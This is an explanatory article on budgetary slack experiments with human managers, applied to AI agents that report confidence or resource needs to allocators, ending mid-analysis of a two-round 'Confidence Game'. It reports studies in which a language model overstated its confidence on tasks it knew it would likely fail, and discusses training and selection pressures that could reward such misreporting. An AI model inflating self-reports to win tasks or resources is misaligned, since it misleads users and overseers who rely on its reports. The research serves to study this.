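# What budgetary slack experiments reveal about AI agents misreporting to win resources

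## How a budget request hides slack

Budgetary slack is padding in a budget, the amount by which a request exceeds what the manager knows the work requires, or by which a target falls short of what the manager can deliver. The manager of a factory or a sales office usually knows more about its costs and capacity than the people who fund it, so they ask the manager what it will need for the coming year. Accountants call this participative budgeting, because the organisation sets the budget partly from what the person who will spend it reports. The practice gives the funders useful information, but it also gives the manager a reason to ask for too much, because the unit can usually keep and use anything it receives beyond its needs.

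Software now makes similar requests. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. It may have to state how confident it is, or how much computing power it needs, before a person or another program decides what to give it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which several agents offer evidence or answers, and the confidence they report determines whose contribution gets attention, computation and weight in the decision. Whether such agents pad their reports as managers do has to be tested, but the accounting experiments are a reasonable source of predictions because they isolate and measure the decision to pad.

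### Two forms of slack, and a legitimate relative

*Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) explains that a manager can create slack by overstating costs or by understating the target that the firm will later use to judge the unit. For example, a division that needs 120,000 dollars might request 150,000 and spend the difference on perks or an easier pace of work. A sales team that can sell 1,000 units might promise 800. If the firm pays a bonus for every unit above target, the team collects it on 200 units that it always expected to sell. If there is no bonus, the team can still work less hard and meet its target.

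Church and colleagues take their definition of budgetary slack from the accounting researchers Dunk and Nouri, and it covers only intentional misestimates. A manager who sincerely expects costs of 150,000 but spends 120,000 has made a forecasting error, and the budget held no slack under this definition.

Spare resources can also help an organisation. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, distinguish budgetary slack from organisational slack, the spare resources that steady a firm in bad times. Church and colleagues acknowledge that some settings may need slack, for example to let a unit react quickly to changing conditions. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) contrast the view that slack is a source of innovation with the view that it is managers' gain at the firm's expense, and note that the standard economic models fit the second view.

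Suppose a manager expects a repair to cost 100, or 150 if a pump has also failed. Requesting 150 and explaining why is prudent, but if the manager has already checked that the pump works, the extra 50 is slack. The figure on the form is the same either way, so identifying the slack requires knowing what the manager knew.

### The Antle and Eppen setting

*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) set up the problem in the form that experimenters still use. It explains why firms give some projects more money than they need while rejecting others that would have been profitable. The model attributes both to private information. The firm's best policy is a hurdle contract, which funds a project at a fixed amount only if the reported cost does not exceed that amount. Under this policy, the firm still overfunds some projects and rejects some profitable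 ones.

Experimenters usually remove the hurdle and watch what managers do. In the version Douthit and Stevens ran, one student plays the manager and another plays the superior, who decides on the budget.

1. Both players know that the project will bring in 200 experimental dollars. Both also know that its cost can be any whole number from 0 to 200, all equally likely.
2. The manager alone sees the actual cost.
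3. The manager sends the superior a budget request, which may not be lower than the actual cost.
4. The superior decides whether to fund the project.
5. If the superior funds it, the superior keeps 200 minus the request and the manager keeps the request minus the actual cost. If the superior refuses, neither earns anything from the project.

The manager also draws a salary of 100 in every round, whatever the superior decides.

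In other experiments, the superior makes no decision. Church and colleagues told participants acting as managers that a fictitious headquarters would fund any request within the possible range of 4,000 to 6,000 lira, the experiment's currency, and would never learn the true cost. An arrangement that funds any request within the range without checking it is called a trust contract. No participant played headquarters because the experimenters feared that managers would then consider what was fair to another student.

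Now suppose that the actual cost is 120. A truthful request of 120 leaves the superior with 80 and the manager with nothing beyond the salary. A request of 200 reverses this. The most slack the manager could claim is therefore 80. A manager who requests 160 claims 40 of it and leaves 40 for the superior. Researchers express this as a slack share:

slack share = (request − actual cost) ÷ (highest possible request − actual cost)

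Here the slack share is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. Many studies instead report an honesty score, which is one minus the slack share. A score of 1 means a truthful report, and 0 means the largest possible lie. In the lira experiment, a manager with a cost of 5,000 who requests 5,800 claims 800 of a possible 1,000 in slack and scores 0.2.

Dividing by the available slack makes rounds with different costs comparable, but the resulting share doesn't show how much a manager took. A manager whose cost is 199 and who requests 200 has a slack share of 1, as does a manager who requests 200 for a project that costs nothing, although the first took one experimental dollar and the second took 200. Both research teams drew their costs in advance and used the same sequence for every group, so chance differences in costs cannot explain a difference between groups.

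In the worked case, a request for $160 is consistent with any actual cost from $0 to $160, so it could contain anywhere from $0 to $160 of slack. The superior can't tell how much from the request alone and needs some idea of how managers behave to interpret it.

### What pure self-interest predicts

Under a trust contract, economic theory predicts that a manager who cares only about money, and who loses nothing by making a false statement, will request the maximum every time, whatever the actual cost. The cost is already fixed when the manager writes the request, so every extra dollar requested adds a dollar to the manager's earnings.

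Giving the superior the power to refuse changes little if the superior, like the manager, cares only about money. Such a superior prefers a profit of one dollar to none, so the manager can ask for 199 and expect to get it. Under this assumption, Douthit and Stevens predict that managers in their setting will report the highest possible cost and superiors will always accept.

If managers behaved this way, their reports would carry no information, because they would request the same amount for a project costing 10 as for one costing 190. The average cost is 100, so the manager would expect to gain about 100 on each project and the superior about nothing. With truthful reporting, the superior would expect to gain about 100 and the manager about nothing. The total is the same in both cases, so this kind of slack moves money from the superior to the manager. The firm loses when superiors who expect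 padding begin to refuse good projects.

Because the prediction is so extreme, departures from it are easy to see and measure. In the worked case, a manager who requests 160 passes up another 40. Douthit and Stevens paid one real dollar for every five experimental dollars in one randomly chosen round, so this restraint would cost the manager eight real dollars if that round were chosen. Possible explanations include a lying cost, which is the loss of satisfaction a person suffers from making a false statement, a sense of fairness towards the superior, and fear that the request will be refused.

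The setting rules out several further explanations for slack. The manager knows the cost exactly, so even a risk-averse manager has no need to request extra as a precaution. The computer pairs the players anonymously and reshuffles them after each round, so they have no reputation to protect. The superior never learns the true cost, so nobody can catch a lie. The experimenters deliberately removed reputation, the risk of being caught and uncertainty about the cost, all of which exist in real organisations.

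### From manager to AI agent

This setting fairly closely resembles one in which an AI agent asks for resources. The superior's role belongs to the allocator, the person or program that hands out resources based on agents' reports.

| Part | Manager in the experiment | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | The actual cost, known exactly | Its chance of success, the tokens or time a task will take, the worth of its contribution, all known roughly |
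| Report | A budget request | A confidence figure, a resource estimate or a rating of its own work |
| Grant | Money | Tasks, computing power, attention or weight in a decision |
| Gain | The request minus the cost, in cash | Reward in training, progress on an instructed goal, or selection for further use |
| What later comes to light | Nothing | The outcome, if the task goes ahead and somebody checks it |

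An agent can misreport only if it knows something worth hiding, and there is evidence that models know something about their own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models predicted their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do.

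Resource needs are harder for an agent to know. Providers measure and bill language model use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 real software repairs, four times each. They also asked the models to inspect each job beforehand and forecast the tokens it would take. The forecasts never correlated with actual use more strongly than 0.39 and were consistently too low, even though an agent should be well placed to make them, since it can see which files it would open and which tools it would call. Part of the difficulty is that two runs of the same model on the same task could differ in token use by as much as thirtyfold.

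*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Before starting work, agents gave ranges that were meant to contain their actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a statistical forecaster trained on records of past runs.

A manager in the laboratory knows the exact cost, so any amount requested above it is slack. But an agent facing a thirtyfold spread has an honest reason to ask for more than its best guess, and an allocator would be wrong to treat the whole margin as padding. The allocator may also be better informed than any superior in the experiments. With enough records of past runs, it might forecast an agent's needs about as well as the agent can, which would make padding easier to detect.

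Of the things agents report, the worth of a contribution is the closest parallel to a manager's budget request. In Zhou and colleagues' model, each agent holds a private belief about the probability that its contribution will prove relevant, and the platform sees only the number the agent submits. The agent can win exposure, credit when the platform routes later work, or influence over the decision. A manager gains a little more with each dollar of padding, but top-K selection gives the resource only to the K agents with the highest reports. A small exaggeration therefore gains an agent nothing unless it lifts the agent over the cutoff, in which case the agent receives the full reward.

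Agents can also understate what they can do. If an allocator judges an agent against the agent's own forecast, the agent has a reason to promise little, like the sales team with the easy target. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) point to another motive in *The Confidence Game*: if the agent reports low confidence and the user keeps the task, the user never sees the agent fail.

### What it means for an agent to gain

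Participants in a budgeting experiment are paid in cash, but an AI agent has no obvious use for a larger allowance, and it would be a mistake to assume that it enjoys one. An inflated report can still be advantageous in several senses.

One is reward in training. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If confident reports win approval, and approval raises the score, training will tend to strengthen them, even if nobody intends this and whether or not the model represents it as a gain. Arghal and colleagues note that tuning on human feedback, which is standard practice, has already produced manipulative and sycophantic behaviour in models.

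An operator's instructions may also give an agent a goal that extra resources would serve, such as bringing in revenue or completing as many tasks as possible. This case most resembles the laboratory experiments, where the experimenter also explains the payoffs in writing before anyone makes a report.

Finally, an agent's report can affect whether anyone uses that agent again. A coordinator may send the next job to agents that rated themselves highly, and developers may keep the version that won the most work. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates two kinds of motivation that this selection could favour. A model might seek reward or continued influence for its own sake, or seek influence as a means to some other end. A single inflated report would probably look the same under either motive.

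Surplus resources may not help an agent much. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same task, success peaked at intermediate cost and then levelled off, and the most expensive runs involved a lot of re-reading and re-editing of the same files. This evidence is not conclusive, because a run that is going badly will both last longer and fail more often. But it suggests that a log of the tokens an agent spent is poor evidence of how many it needed, since an agent with a generous allowance may simply use it up.

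### Misreporting and miscalibration

Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure of success but succeeds on 60% of such tasks. If it believes the 90%, it is miscalibrated, meaning that its sincere confidence does not match its success rate. It could instead be misreporting, which is stating something other than what it believes, if it believes 60% but says 90% to win the task. It could also be doing both, for example by believing 75% and saying 90%.

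Coding agents provide a fairly clean example of miscalibration. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each solution was to be correct. The second agent's answers didn't affect any decision or earn it any reward. With one model, Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the actual success rate was 22%.

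To study misreporting, Arghal and colleagues had a language model play a game in which an agent collects a fee whenever the user hands it a task, even if it then fails. They told the model its true chance of success each time, so a false report could not be an honest mistake about its own ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had just been told it would probably fail.

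Overconfidence and deliberate exaggeration call for different remedies. An allocator can correct for a sincere but overconfident agent by discounting its figures according to its past accuracy. If the agent is exaggerating to win, the same discount may only lead it to exaggerate more, so the allocator has to change how it rewards reports.

Success rates alone cannot show whether an agent misjudged its needs or misreported them, and the two errors can cancel out. Models tend to underestimate their token use, so an agent might believe that a job needs one million tokens, request two million, and turn out to need two million. The request would be accurate, but the agent would still have misreported. Researchers therefore need to know what the agent believed. Budget experiments make this possible because the experimenter tells the manager the cost and records it. Researchers can also do this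 by telling a model its odds of success.

On real tasks, researchers can't assign a model its belief, so they have to ask for it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated a model's belief as the answer it gave consistently to neutral questions about a fact, then pressured the model to say something else. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie and a false belief as an inaccuracy, so a model could be honest but wrong, or lie despite knowing the truth. Arghal and colleagues used a similar comparison on mathematics questions. When they asked their model plainly, its average stated confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap was 0.192. By this measure, the model's ordinary overconfidence accounts for half of the gap in the game and the incentive for the other half.

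Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, call a report calibrated when it equals the reporter's own belief, so the miscalibration in their title is what most people would call misreporting. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, for stated probabilities that match how often things happen.

The method's weakest point is probably that the neutral answer is itself a report. If training has rewarded a model for sounding confident, it may exaggerate even when nothing in the prompt invites it to, and the comparison would count that exaggeration as sincere belief. The extra confidence that appears when a prize is at stake is better evidence of misreporting than any overconfidence already in the neutral answer.

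## How honest managers are when lying pays

Experimenters have had many people request budgets when nobody could catch them lying. Most asked for less than the maximum, although a manager who cared only about money would request the maximum every time.

Later researchers usually start from *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001). Participants acting as managers privately saw a randomly drawn production cost, then requested a budget under a trust contract, which let them keep any padding. They gave up money to submit honest or partly honest reports, and they did not lie more when lying paid more. Evans and colleagues concluded that managers prefer to be honest, which reduces slack. Douthit and Stevens cite the study as evidence that this honesty can also make a firm more efficient.

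How honestly people report depends on the setting. Brown et al. (2014) used a similar budgeting task to study whether ranking people changes how truthfully they report. They note that earlier experiments had traced differences in honesty to fairness concerns, group incentives, the precision of the information system and who has authority over the budget. So there is probably no single human level of honesty to compare other reporters with, and it is more useful to ask what limits people's lying.

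Budget requests are an awkward place to begin, because a manager who pads one both makes a false statement and takes money from somebody. A simpler experiment leaves out the firm, the superior and the project.

### A private die roll

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a die and told them their first roll would set their payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students rolled in private and typed in the result, while the experimenters stayed out of the room. The experimenters encouraged everyone to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but actually so that no incriminating number would be left showing.

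Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied. But a fair die produces each result a sixth of the time, so the researchers knew what a group of honest students would report.

| Payoff reported (francs) | If everyone were honest | First-time participants (389) | People taking part a second time (111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
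| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% |

The 6.4% of students who reported a payoff of zero had no financial reason to lie. If they all told the truth, they were the honest students who rolled a 6, which paid nothing. An honest student has a one in six chance of rolling a 6, so honest students would make up about six times that share, or 39% of the group. This is an upper limit, because a few students might have reported zero after rolling something better.

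A similar calculation gives the share of full liars, who would report a 5 whatever they rolled. About 17% of students would have rolled a 5 by chance, which leaves 18% who reported one falsely. Some people who were willing to lie will also have rolled a real 5, so the researchers multiplied the 18% by 6/5 to get an upper limit of 22%. They describe roughly another fifth as partial liars, who reported more than they rolled but less than the maximum. The shares don't add up to 100% because they come from group frequencies, and some people fit none of the three descriptions.

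The average report was 3.52 francs. It would have been 2.50 if everyone had reported honestly and 5 if everyone had lied. The group therefore took about 41% of the extra money it could have gained by lying, equivalent to a slack share of 0.41.

*The moral cost of lying* (2020) also reports that most people do not cheat as much as they can, in the laboratory or outside it, though a large minority do. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe an experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) in which participants who marked their own tests claimed about 10% more correct answers than those whose tests the experimenter checked, and nobody claimed a perfect score.

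However, the 39% is less stable than it looks. The die roll took under ten minutes and came at the end of other experiments, so 111 students happened to do it twice. Their average report rose from 3.15 francs to 4.04. By the method above, only 27% of them were honest the second time, and 42% lied as much as they could. A different calculation from the same data puts the honest share at 35% or more, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the rise in reports is much too large to be due to chance. Most budgeting decisions in firms recur every year, and how honestly people report the first time may be a poor guide to how honestly they report after many rounds.

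### Putting a price on lying

The usual explanation for partial lies is a lying cost, meaning the dissatisfaction managers get from lying. Church et al. (2019), drawing on a budgeting model by the accounting researcher Mittendorf (2006), describe managers as weighing this dissatisfaction against the satisfaction they get from wealth. If each further dollar of exaggeration feels worse than the one before, a manager will pad the request only up to some point.

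A small model shows how this works. Suppose that a manager who claims slack *s* gains *s* in money and suffers a loss of (*k*/2) × *s*². The number *k* measures how much this manager dislikes lying. The manager's overall satisfaction is:

satisfaction = *s* − (*k*/2) × *s*²

Each extra dollar of slack earns the manager one more dollar. It also adds about *k* × *s* to the manager's loss from discomfort, an amount that is close to zero for a small lie and grows as the lie gets bigger. The manager stops when the added money and the added discomfort are equal, at *s* = 1/*k*. With *k* = 0.02, the best amount of slack for the manager is 50, which brings a gain of 50 in money and a loss of 25 in discomfort.

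The actual cost of the project does not appear in this answer. The manager wants 50 of slack on every project, and takes less only when less is available. In the setting that Douthit and Stevens used, where a request can't exceed 200, the model gives these results:

| Actual cost | Most slack available | Slack claimed | Request | Slack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 50 | 70 | 0.28 |
| 120 | 80 | 50 | 170 | 0.63 |
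| 170 | 30 | 30 | 200 | 1.00 |

The same manager looks fairly honest on a cheap project and completely dishonest on an expensive one, even though the manager's attitude hasn't changed. Across all possible costs, this manager's slack share averages about 0.60, but total slack is only about 44% of the total money available.

A manager with *k* = 0.005 wants 200 of slack and so always requests the maximum. A manager who refuses even a one-dollar lie would need a *k* of at least 2, a hundred times the value in the example. It seems more natural to suppose that such managers feel a fixed cost when they tell any lie. In the example, the best lie leaves the manager 25 better off, so a fixed cost above 25 would keep the manager honest.

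### How the model does against the data

The model can account for honest people and for people who lie to the full, but it fails on the number 4.

In the die experiment, a student whose aversion to lying limits the exaggeration to two francs reports 2 after rolling a zero, 3 after a 1, 4 after a 2, and 5, the maximum, after any higher roll. Each report below 5 therefore comes from at most one roll, and the same is true for students who exaggerate by one franc or three. In any mix of such students, no number below 5 can make up more than a sixth of the reports. Yet 27.2% of students reported a 4. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that simple lying aversion cannot produce this pattern.

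The effects of changing the payoffs are also hard to explain. If people's discomfort with lying depends on how far a statement is from the truth, tripling the payoff for each step should triple the size of their lies. If it depends on the money gained, their lies should shrink to a third of the size, which would earn them the same sum as before. The researchers tripled the payoffs and found neither change. Fewer students reported a 5 (32.5%, against 39.2% in the comparison group) and more reported a 4, but with about 80 students in each group, the overall difference could easily have arisen by chance. Evans and colleagues found that managers did not lie more as the gain rose, which is also hard to reconcile with discomfort that depends only on the distance from the truth.

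In another version, a report of 4 paid 4.90 francs, only 0.10 francs less than a report of 5. A liar whose discomfort grows with the size of the lie should nearly always stop at 4. Yet 32% of students reported a 5, almost twice the rate expected from honest reports. The size of the lie seems to have mattered very little to these people once they had decided to lie. *The moral cost of lying* calls it a near consensus that moral costs rise with the size of the lie, but the die data safely support this only "for at least some people".

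Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi discuss a more flexible model by the economist Kartik (2009), which includes the model with *k* as a special case. In Kartik's model, each further step of exaggeration hurts more as the report gets higher and hurts less if the true number was high. It can produce a surplus of 4s if the last step, from 4 to 5, is especially painful. But it is hard to say why that step should be, since it adds the same distance from the truth as the step from 3 to 4.

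Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that reporting a roll of 5 looks like a lie. They asked 60 other students to guess what people had reported, and paid them for accuracy. The 41 who had never taken part guessed on average that 28% of reports were 5s and 17% were 4s. About 60% of them did not expect a surplus of 4s. These observers would take a 4 for an honest roll, so a student who reports one gets most of the money and keeps some deniability. Students who had taken part before were more suspicious of both numbers.

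Students may have been disguising their lies from the experimenter, who could see each report but not the roll. To test this, the researchers gave students an envelope of coins, had them take out what they were owed and let them drop the rest into a box by the door, so nobody could connect a sum with a person. Of these students, 24% took four francs, compared with 29% in the group whose envelopes the experimenter could identify, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly. If students were hiding their lies from somebody, it was mostly not the experimenter. The researchers think people were probably protecting their opinion of themselves, but do not claim that this was the only motive.

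Some students may have disliked appearing greedy. To test this, the researchers let 34 students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs, with no die and so nothing to lie about. Of these, 85% took the full 5 francs, compared with the 35% who reported a 5 when there was a die. The group was small, but the difference is large. Modesty may explain some of the 4s, but it can't explain why so many students accepted one or two francs when they could have typed a larger number.

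### Honesty or fairness

Interpreting budget experiments also requires the comparison between taking money and lying to get it. Aversion to lying could explain why the manager in the earlier example requests 160 for a project that costs 120, since a manager with *k* = 0.025 wants exactly 40 of slack. But the request also splits the surplus of 80 evenly, so a manager who has no objection to lying and thinks equal shares are fair would ask for the same amount.

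An honesty score of 0.5 may have little to do with honesty. In *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) raised this objection to earlier studies, which had treated slack as a direct measure of dishonesty. To address it, they changed the wording while keeping the money the same.

In one version, the manager had to state the project's cost, so requesting 160 for a project that cost 120 meant making a false statement. In the other, the manager proposed how much of the project's profit the superior should get. Offering the superior 40 had the same financial result as requesting 160, but it could not be false because it made no claim about the cost. A concern for fairness should affect both versions equally. If managers claim less slack when they have to state a cost, the difference measures how much their reluctance to make a false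 statement reduces slack beyond any effect of fairness.

Rankin and colleagues also varied whether the superior could refuse the manager's request. When the superior could not, managers who had to make a factual assertion claimed less slack than managers who proposed a split. This is fairly direct evidence that managers are averse to lying, because the decision was otherwise the same. When the superior could refuse, the wording made no detectable difference to the slack claimed.

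The reason, judging by a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, may be that managers facing a superior who could refuse saw the exchange as a negotiation, whereas those who decided alone were more inclined to see an ethical question. Rankin and colleagues interpret this as crowding out, meaning that outside control displaced the managers' own motive to be honest. Binghamton University's *Earnest money*, an article about the research, says that managers were most honest when they had the final say, but that the firm still gained from keeping control with the superior. Both can be true because managers who fear a refusal may ask for less even if honesty doesn't motivate them.

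The negotiation reading is plausible, because a budget request that the superior can refuse has the structure of an ultimatum game. In this economics experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. According to Douthit and Stevens's summary of the research, proposers commonly offer 30 to 50% of the sum, and responders commonly reject offers below 20%. Players expect an opening offer to be self-interested, like a house buyer's first bid, and a budget figure that everyone regards as a bid may not feel like a lie.

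If Rankin and colleagues are right, honesty would matter much less in real budgeting, where a superior can nearly always reject a request.

### When the superior's pay is hidden

Douthit and Stevens thought the laboratory setting might be affecting how honest managers were. Managers in these experiments usually know exactly what the superior will earn, which draws their attention to how the money is divided. In a firm, a manager seldom knows how a project will affect the superior's pay. Their first experiment therefore kept the superior's power to reject the budget and varied whether the manager had to make a factual assertion and whether the manager could work out the superior's pay.

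They controlled the second through the manager's salary. Every superior started each round with 100 experimental dollars and had to spend all of it on the manager's salary. In the public condition, both sides knew this. In the private condition, the manager knew the salary came from the superior's funds but not how large those funds were, and so could not tell which of them would end up richer.

Each of the four conditions had 15 managers and 15 superiors, who played 20 rounds.

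| | Manager proposes a split | Manager states the cost | Reduction in slack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior's pay hidden: slack share | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Superior's pay known: slack share | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Superior's pay hidden: requests refused | 32% | 29% | |
| Superior's pay known: requests refused | 34% | 22% | |

When the superior's pay was hidden, requiring managers to state a cost rather than propose a split reduced the slack share by a third (p < 0.001). This shows that the power to refuse does not always crowd out honesty. Superiors earned an average of 49 experimental dollars per round from projects when managers stated costs, compared with 30 when managers proposed splits. When the superior's pay was known, the reduction in slack was small and only marginally significant (p = 0.094). The wording also mattered in a second experiment, in which superiors chose the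 manager's salary.

Managers who proposed a split kept 56 to 61% of the surplus, within the 50 to 70% that proposers usually keep in an ordinary ultimatum game. Managers who stated a cost to a superior whose pay they didn't know kept noticeably less. Fear of refusal can't easily explain this, since the superior could refuse in every condition. However, superiors in the second experiment were more likely to refuse an equally generous request if it came as a statement of cost. Managers may have sensed that superiors would punish a suspicious cost figure more readily than a stingy offer, in which case part of the 0.20 would reflect caution rather than honesty.

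Douthit and Stevens attribute the weaker effect under public pay to a conflict between honesty and fairness. A truthful request gives the superior the whole surplus, so a manager who wants a fair share has to lie. A manager who can see both sides' earnings is more likely to think about fairness, which then competes with the reluctance to lie. In the questionnaire, managers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had wanted both parties to have even payoffs. The average was 4.7 when they knew the superior's pay and 3.4 when they didn't. Once the researchers controlled for these answers, the difference between the public and private conditions was no longer significant, but the effect of having to state a cost remained.

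The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the wording effect. The claim that wording mattered more when pay was hidden rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.026), and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold. People also answered the questionnaire after playing, so they may have chosen answers that justified how they had played.

The salary is another reason to doubt that fairness conflicted with honesty in this setting. Managers who know that the superior has spent everything on the salary can see that they will finish with 100 plus any slack, while the superior gets only the profit from the project. The average project cost about 100, so a truthful request left the superior with about 100 as well. Honest reporting would therefore have brought payoffs close to even over the 20 rounds. On a project costing 120, an honest manager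 would already have been ahead, and any slack would have widened the gap. Fairness conflicts with honesty here only if managers looked at the surplus from the project and ignored the salary they had already received. They may well have done so, because people often judge a deal by itself, but the slack shares don't show whether they did. Managers who knew the superior's pay took more slack when they stated a cost and less when they proposed a split, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

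Douthit and Stevens also changed who paid the manager's salary. The experimenter paid it in Rankin and colleagues' version, but the superior paid it in theirs, which might have made managers feel that they owed the superior something. Even when the superior's pay was known, Douthit and Stevens found a marginal effect of wording, whereas Rankin and colleagues had found none. With only 15 managers in each condition, that difference could be due to who paid the salary or to chance.

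### Being honest and looking honest

A manager might avoid a false statement because they dislike lying or because they dislike being taken for a liar. Douthit and Stevens acknowledge that their method does not distinguish between these motives. Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019), in *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward*, tried to separate them. They also argued that Rankin and colleagues' comparison still mixes honesty with fairness, because any lie the manager avoids would have taken money from the superior.

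One experiment was designed so that a lie would change nobody's earnings. An investor decides whether to hand money to a manager. The money multiplies by ten, but the manager must then cover a random production cost that the investor can't see. The manager chooses how much to take as personal pay, returns the remainder and sends a report. Pairs are anonymous and change every round.

Say that the investment yields 100, production costs 40 and the manager takes 30, so that 30 goes back to the investor. The researchers compared three kinds of report:

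- A combined report shows only what the investor gets back. The 70 spent on production and pay is a single amount, so the manager can hide the pay without saying anything false.
- An accurate breakdown shows 40 for production and 30 for pay, and the manager cannot alter it.
- An adjustable breakdown lets the manager decide what to call production cost. The manager could report 60 for production and 10 for pay.

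The investor receives 30 in every case. With the adjustable breakdown, the manager gains no money from the false figures and only looks less greedy.

Managers returned more to investors under the accurate breakdown than under the combined report, as they would if they cared how they looked. Under the adjustable breakdown, they returned no more than under the combined report, and they labelled some of their own pay as production cost. Managers who mislabelled more of their pay also tended to return less. Investors underestimated how much pay managers mislabelled.

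Abdel-Rahim and colleagues conclude that honesty added nothing to managers' restraint, and that the wish to look like a good steward of the investor's money mattered far more. But the equal returns are weak evidence that honesty added nothing. An adjustable breakdown gives managers cover, which should make them take more, but it also confronts them with a lie, which should make them take less. The researchers described both possibilities in advance. If the two effects were about the same size, the returns would still be equal.

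Their second experiment dealt with part of this problem by letting managers choose between the combined report and the adjustable breakdown. A manager who wanted to hide high pay but disliked lying could simply choose the combined report. About 70% chose the breakdown instead, even when the investor learned of the choice only after investing, so it could not have helped attract the money. Managers who chose the breakdown still moved a good deal of their pay into production costs, though less than in the first experiment. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong and general dislike of making false statements.

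On average, the managers did not regard moving their pay into production costs as dishonest, though the investors did. This may reconcile the result with the budget experiments, since an aversion to lying won't stop people from doing something they don't consider a lie. Choosing a heading for an expense involves some interpretation, whereas someone who states "this project costs 160" after reading that it costs 120 knows the statement is false. Rankin and colleagues and Douthit and Stevens may have found an effect of honesty because the factual assertion in their experiments was so plain. Real budget requests are usually closer to the expense headings, because they contain estimates, contingencies and categories that a manager can stretch without having to think of the result as false.

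*Honest Lies*, another study using self-reported die rolls, also attributes partial cheating mainly to the wish to look honest, and little to a dislike of telling the biggest possible lie. In the study, 95% of participants were willing to pay something to look honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once participants had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could.

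This is hard to reconcile with the sealed-envelope experiment in Zurich, where students still cheated only partially even though nobody could have traced the money to them. People may want to appear honest partly to themselves, and may need some evidence of their own honesty before they can cheat comfortably. This would explain both results, but neither experiment tests it directly.

Researchers might be able to tell these motives apart by how each manager's requests change with the project's cost, but not by average slack shares. When a project costs 120, a manager with a lying cost of *k* = 0.025 and a manager who wants to split the surplus evenly both request 160. When it costs 20, the manager with the lying cost requests 60 and the one who wants an even split requests 110. A manager who cares mainly about looking honest would have reason to request the same believable figure, perhaps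 150, for both projects.

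## Whether language models hold back from lying

Nobody appears to have published a run of the Antle and Eppen budget task with language models as the managers, so models' slack share can't be compared with humans'. The closest experiments on agents and budgets are about spending. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that varies whether a coding agent knows its spending limit and whether anything enforces that limit. The agent never requests the money, so it has no opportunity to overstate what it needs.

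The closest substitute is a game by Arghal and colleagues in which an agent reports its own confidence. As in the budget task, the model has a private number and a reason to overstate it, and the researchers know the true figure. But in this game a failed lie can damage the model's reputation, a risk that the budget experiments deliberately removed. This makes restraint harder to interpret, because an agent with no objection to lying may still tell the truth sometimes to protect its reputation.

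### The Confidence Game

A user has a task that is worth 1.00 to her if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort that she counts as a loss of 0.50, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10, which she pays even if the agent fails. Doing it herself leaves her with 0.50. Delegating leaves her with 0.90 if the agent succeeds and a loss of 0.10 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

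The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones. It learns which kind of task it has, then reports one of those two figures to the user, who can't check it. Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one.

The game lasts two rounds, and the user starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most. An able agent draws easy tasks 80% of the time, and a less able one draws them 20%. The user revises both beliefs after the first round. If she delegated the task, she knows whether the agent succeeded, but if she did it herself, she has only its report.

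### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, the agent has no future fee to protect. If the user delegates after high reports and not after low ones, every strategic agent will send a high report.

The first round is less obvious, because an agent that bluffs, by claiming high confidence on a hard task, might lose its second fee if it fails. If the user expects even strategic agents to report truthfully in this round, she will assume that any high report came from an easy task. She will put a failure down to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks go wrong anyway, and it won't change her view of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent can therefore bluff without risking its second fee, so universal honesty can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

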